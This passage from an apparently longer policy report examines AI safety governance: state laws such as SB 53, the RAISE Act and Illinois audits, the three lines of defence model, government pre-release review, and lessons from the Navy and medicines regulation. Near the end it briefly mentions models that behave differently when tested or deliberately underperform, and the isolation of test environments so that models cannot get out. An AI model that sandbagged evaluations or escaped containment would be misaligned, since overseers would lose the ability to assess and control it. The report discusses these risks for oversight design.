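California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the framework must cover internal governance and that developers must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, according to a summary by BillTrack50.

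SB 53 makes companies legally accountable for keeping their own commitments, so how much it could protect safety staff depends on what the company has promised. If OpenAI wrote a veto for its Safety Advisory Group into its framework, a chief executive who ignored the veto might break the law. But OpenAI's current framework gives leadership the final say, so a chief executive who rejects the group's advice is still following the framework. A company that wants to avoid legal trouble therefore has a reason to promise its safety staff as little as possible.

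Outsiders would also struggle to find out whether a company had kept its word. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly calls the law "foundational but limited".

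New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports that fines for a first violation reach $1 million. In the earlier invented example, holding back a model for two weeks delayed $93 million in revenue, so a fine of that size would hardly affect the decision, though the bad publicity might.

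Illinois addresses the problem of verification with SB 315, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Annual audits are too infrequent to check most releases as they happen. OpenAI, for example, planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after its predecessor. But an audit could still reveal a pattern, such as executives repeatedly shortening tests.

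The quality of these audits will depend on the auditors. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that California has passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is also considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

### Three lines of defence

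Many of these rules resemble a model that banks and other large companies already use to divide responsibility for risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could adopt it. The first line is the managers who build and sell a product, who also manage its risks. The second line is risk specialists, who help and challenge those managers. The third line is internal auditors, who are independent of management, check everyone else's work and report to the board.

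| Role | White House Accord | European code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who build models and manage the danger | Controls on models | Heads of research or product | Developers publish how they manage risk |
| Specialists who challenge them | Perhaps the internal team | A senior executive with no research or product duties | Developers describe their own arrangements |
| Auditors | Outside auditor, and perhaps the internal team | Internal audit, with outside help as appropriate | Annual outside audit in Illinois from 2028 |
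| Board | Independent committee | Committee or other independent body | Developers describe their own arrangements |

The Accord's internal team could belong in either of two rows. Its job, like an auditor's, is to check whether controls work, and the Accord mentions "internal and external auditors" when describing the board committee. If the team is an audit team, the Accord gives nobody the specific job of challenging a release plan before executives approve it.

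Even a company that filled every row would not have given its safety staff a veto. Schuett counts legal and compliance staff as part of the second line only if they have no decision-making power. In this report's terms, under the model, risk specialists can advise and auditors have the right to be heard by the board. By contrast, the Navy's technical authority can rule out an option.

There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. In one small survey of audit chiefs at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but perceptions are a weak test. Research on mandatory risk committees at banks was no more encouraging.

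Critics of the model also point to problems that recur throughout the older cases. Risk specialists may be too close to the people who earn the profits, may lack the skill to challenge them, or may see only what those people choose to show them. When several groups are in charge of safety, each may assume that another has dealt with a problem. Schuett seems right that a company can reduce these problems by implementing the model well, and that the model would probably uncover some gaps.

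### When the government decides

A government can also stop a model that a company's executives and safety staff have both approved. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked companies for a month of access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The change followed resistance from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

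The order set up a voluntary arrangement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer had presumably approved both models, and the department overrode that approval. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

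Companies met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the reviews. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government still kept the rules private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. Secrecy may keep some sensitive tests from leaking, but it also makes government review less useful to safety staff. A safety researcher who doesn't know the government's standard can only guess whether a model would fail it, whereas a quality manager in a medicines factory can show an executive the exact limit that a batch has failed.

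Dario Amodei wants Congress to put stronger powers into law. In the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. He opposes a general pause.

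Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The objection has some force, because large companies can afford rules that smaller ones can't. If outside testing cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.1 percent for one earning $20 billion. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would remove much of this unfairness. A power to block the riskiest training would also fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, which weakens the claim that the plan would protect their lead. Even if Sacks is right that Anthropic would benefit, it doesn't follow that the plan is bad.

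A regulator with the power to block a model could help safety staff, because their warnings would count for more if executives knew that an official might reach the same conclusion and act on it. But a regulator can also undercut them. Senior managers at the Federal Aviation Administration sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, so moving a decision to the government doesn't guarantee that the people who understand the danger will win the argument.

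### Would the older methods work for AI?

All these proposals borrow from older industries, and the borrowing is controversial. Supporters argue that some methods have worked for technologies with very little in common. Independent challenge helped NASA decide to bring Starliner back without its crew. Medicines law makes a named person accountable for every batch. The Navy won't certify a submarine without evidence. These methods deal mainly with how people behave when a deadline is close, and employees of AI companies face deadlines too.

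The European code already includes something close to a safety case. Before selling a model, a company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state when that justification would no longer hold. If the company relied on a filter that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, for example, it might have to specify that the justification fails once users find a reliable way around it. Safety staff could then base their objections on the company's own written argument.

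The main argument against copying these industries is that AI has no agreed technical specification for an authority to enforce. Models may also behave differently during tests, and the code requires testers to guard against models that deliberately underperform. The code describes finding the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and OpenAI makes a similar point about safety cases. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe, a safety researcher given a veto may only be guessing, as an executive would be.

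However, this objection applies much more strongly to some dangers than to others. The code lists security measures such as keeping a register of every device that stores an unreleased model, encrypting the model with at least 256-bit security, and checking at least every six months who has access to it. An inspector could verify these almost as easily as they could check a weld record. An AI company could start with a narrow scope, as SUBSAFE does, and give a technical authority control over security and the isolation of test environments. That authority could have refused to let OpenAI's tests run in July until the company had shown that the models couldn't get out. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a well-secured model gives too much help to someone making a weapon.

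AI methods also change within months, so a written standard can quickly become obsolete. The code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, which is slow by the industry's standards. But the Navy changed its submarine rules about once every three and a half months in the programme's early years, and kept enforcing them. The comparison is imperfect because the physics of seawater stayed the same while the Navy learned, whereas AI developers have to learn about a system that they are also replacing. The code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, which keeps the requirement current as methods change but gives executives more room to dispute what it means.

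A company that stops may also fall behind rivals that don't. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each country is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which wouldn't require the two countries to trust each other. Even American companies may find it hard to slow down together, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination, according to Crowell & Moring.

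This is a good argument against some pauses, but it doesn't show who should decide on them, because a safety officer can consider what rivals will do just as a chief executive can. It supports executive control only if safety staff would ignore competition or executives would judge it better. Executives probably know more about rivals' plans, but they also have more to gain from concluding that a rival is about to overtake them.

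The overlap between safety and capability research may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so the same researchers often do both kinds of work. Schuett adds that AI companies focus more on research than most other companies do, so lessons from elsewhere might not carry over. A company could forbid its safety reviewers from helping to build models, but they might soon lose touch with the technology. If they stay involved, they may end up reviewing their own work or that of close colleagues.

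The Navy reduces this problem by borrowing most of its auditors from other sites, but AI companies can't easily lend researchers to competitors, who would see trade secrets there. Outside evaluators working inside several companies could fill a similar role if the companies gave them enough access and computing power to run their own tests.
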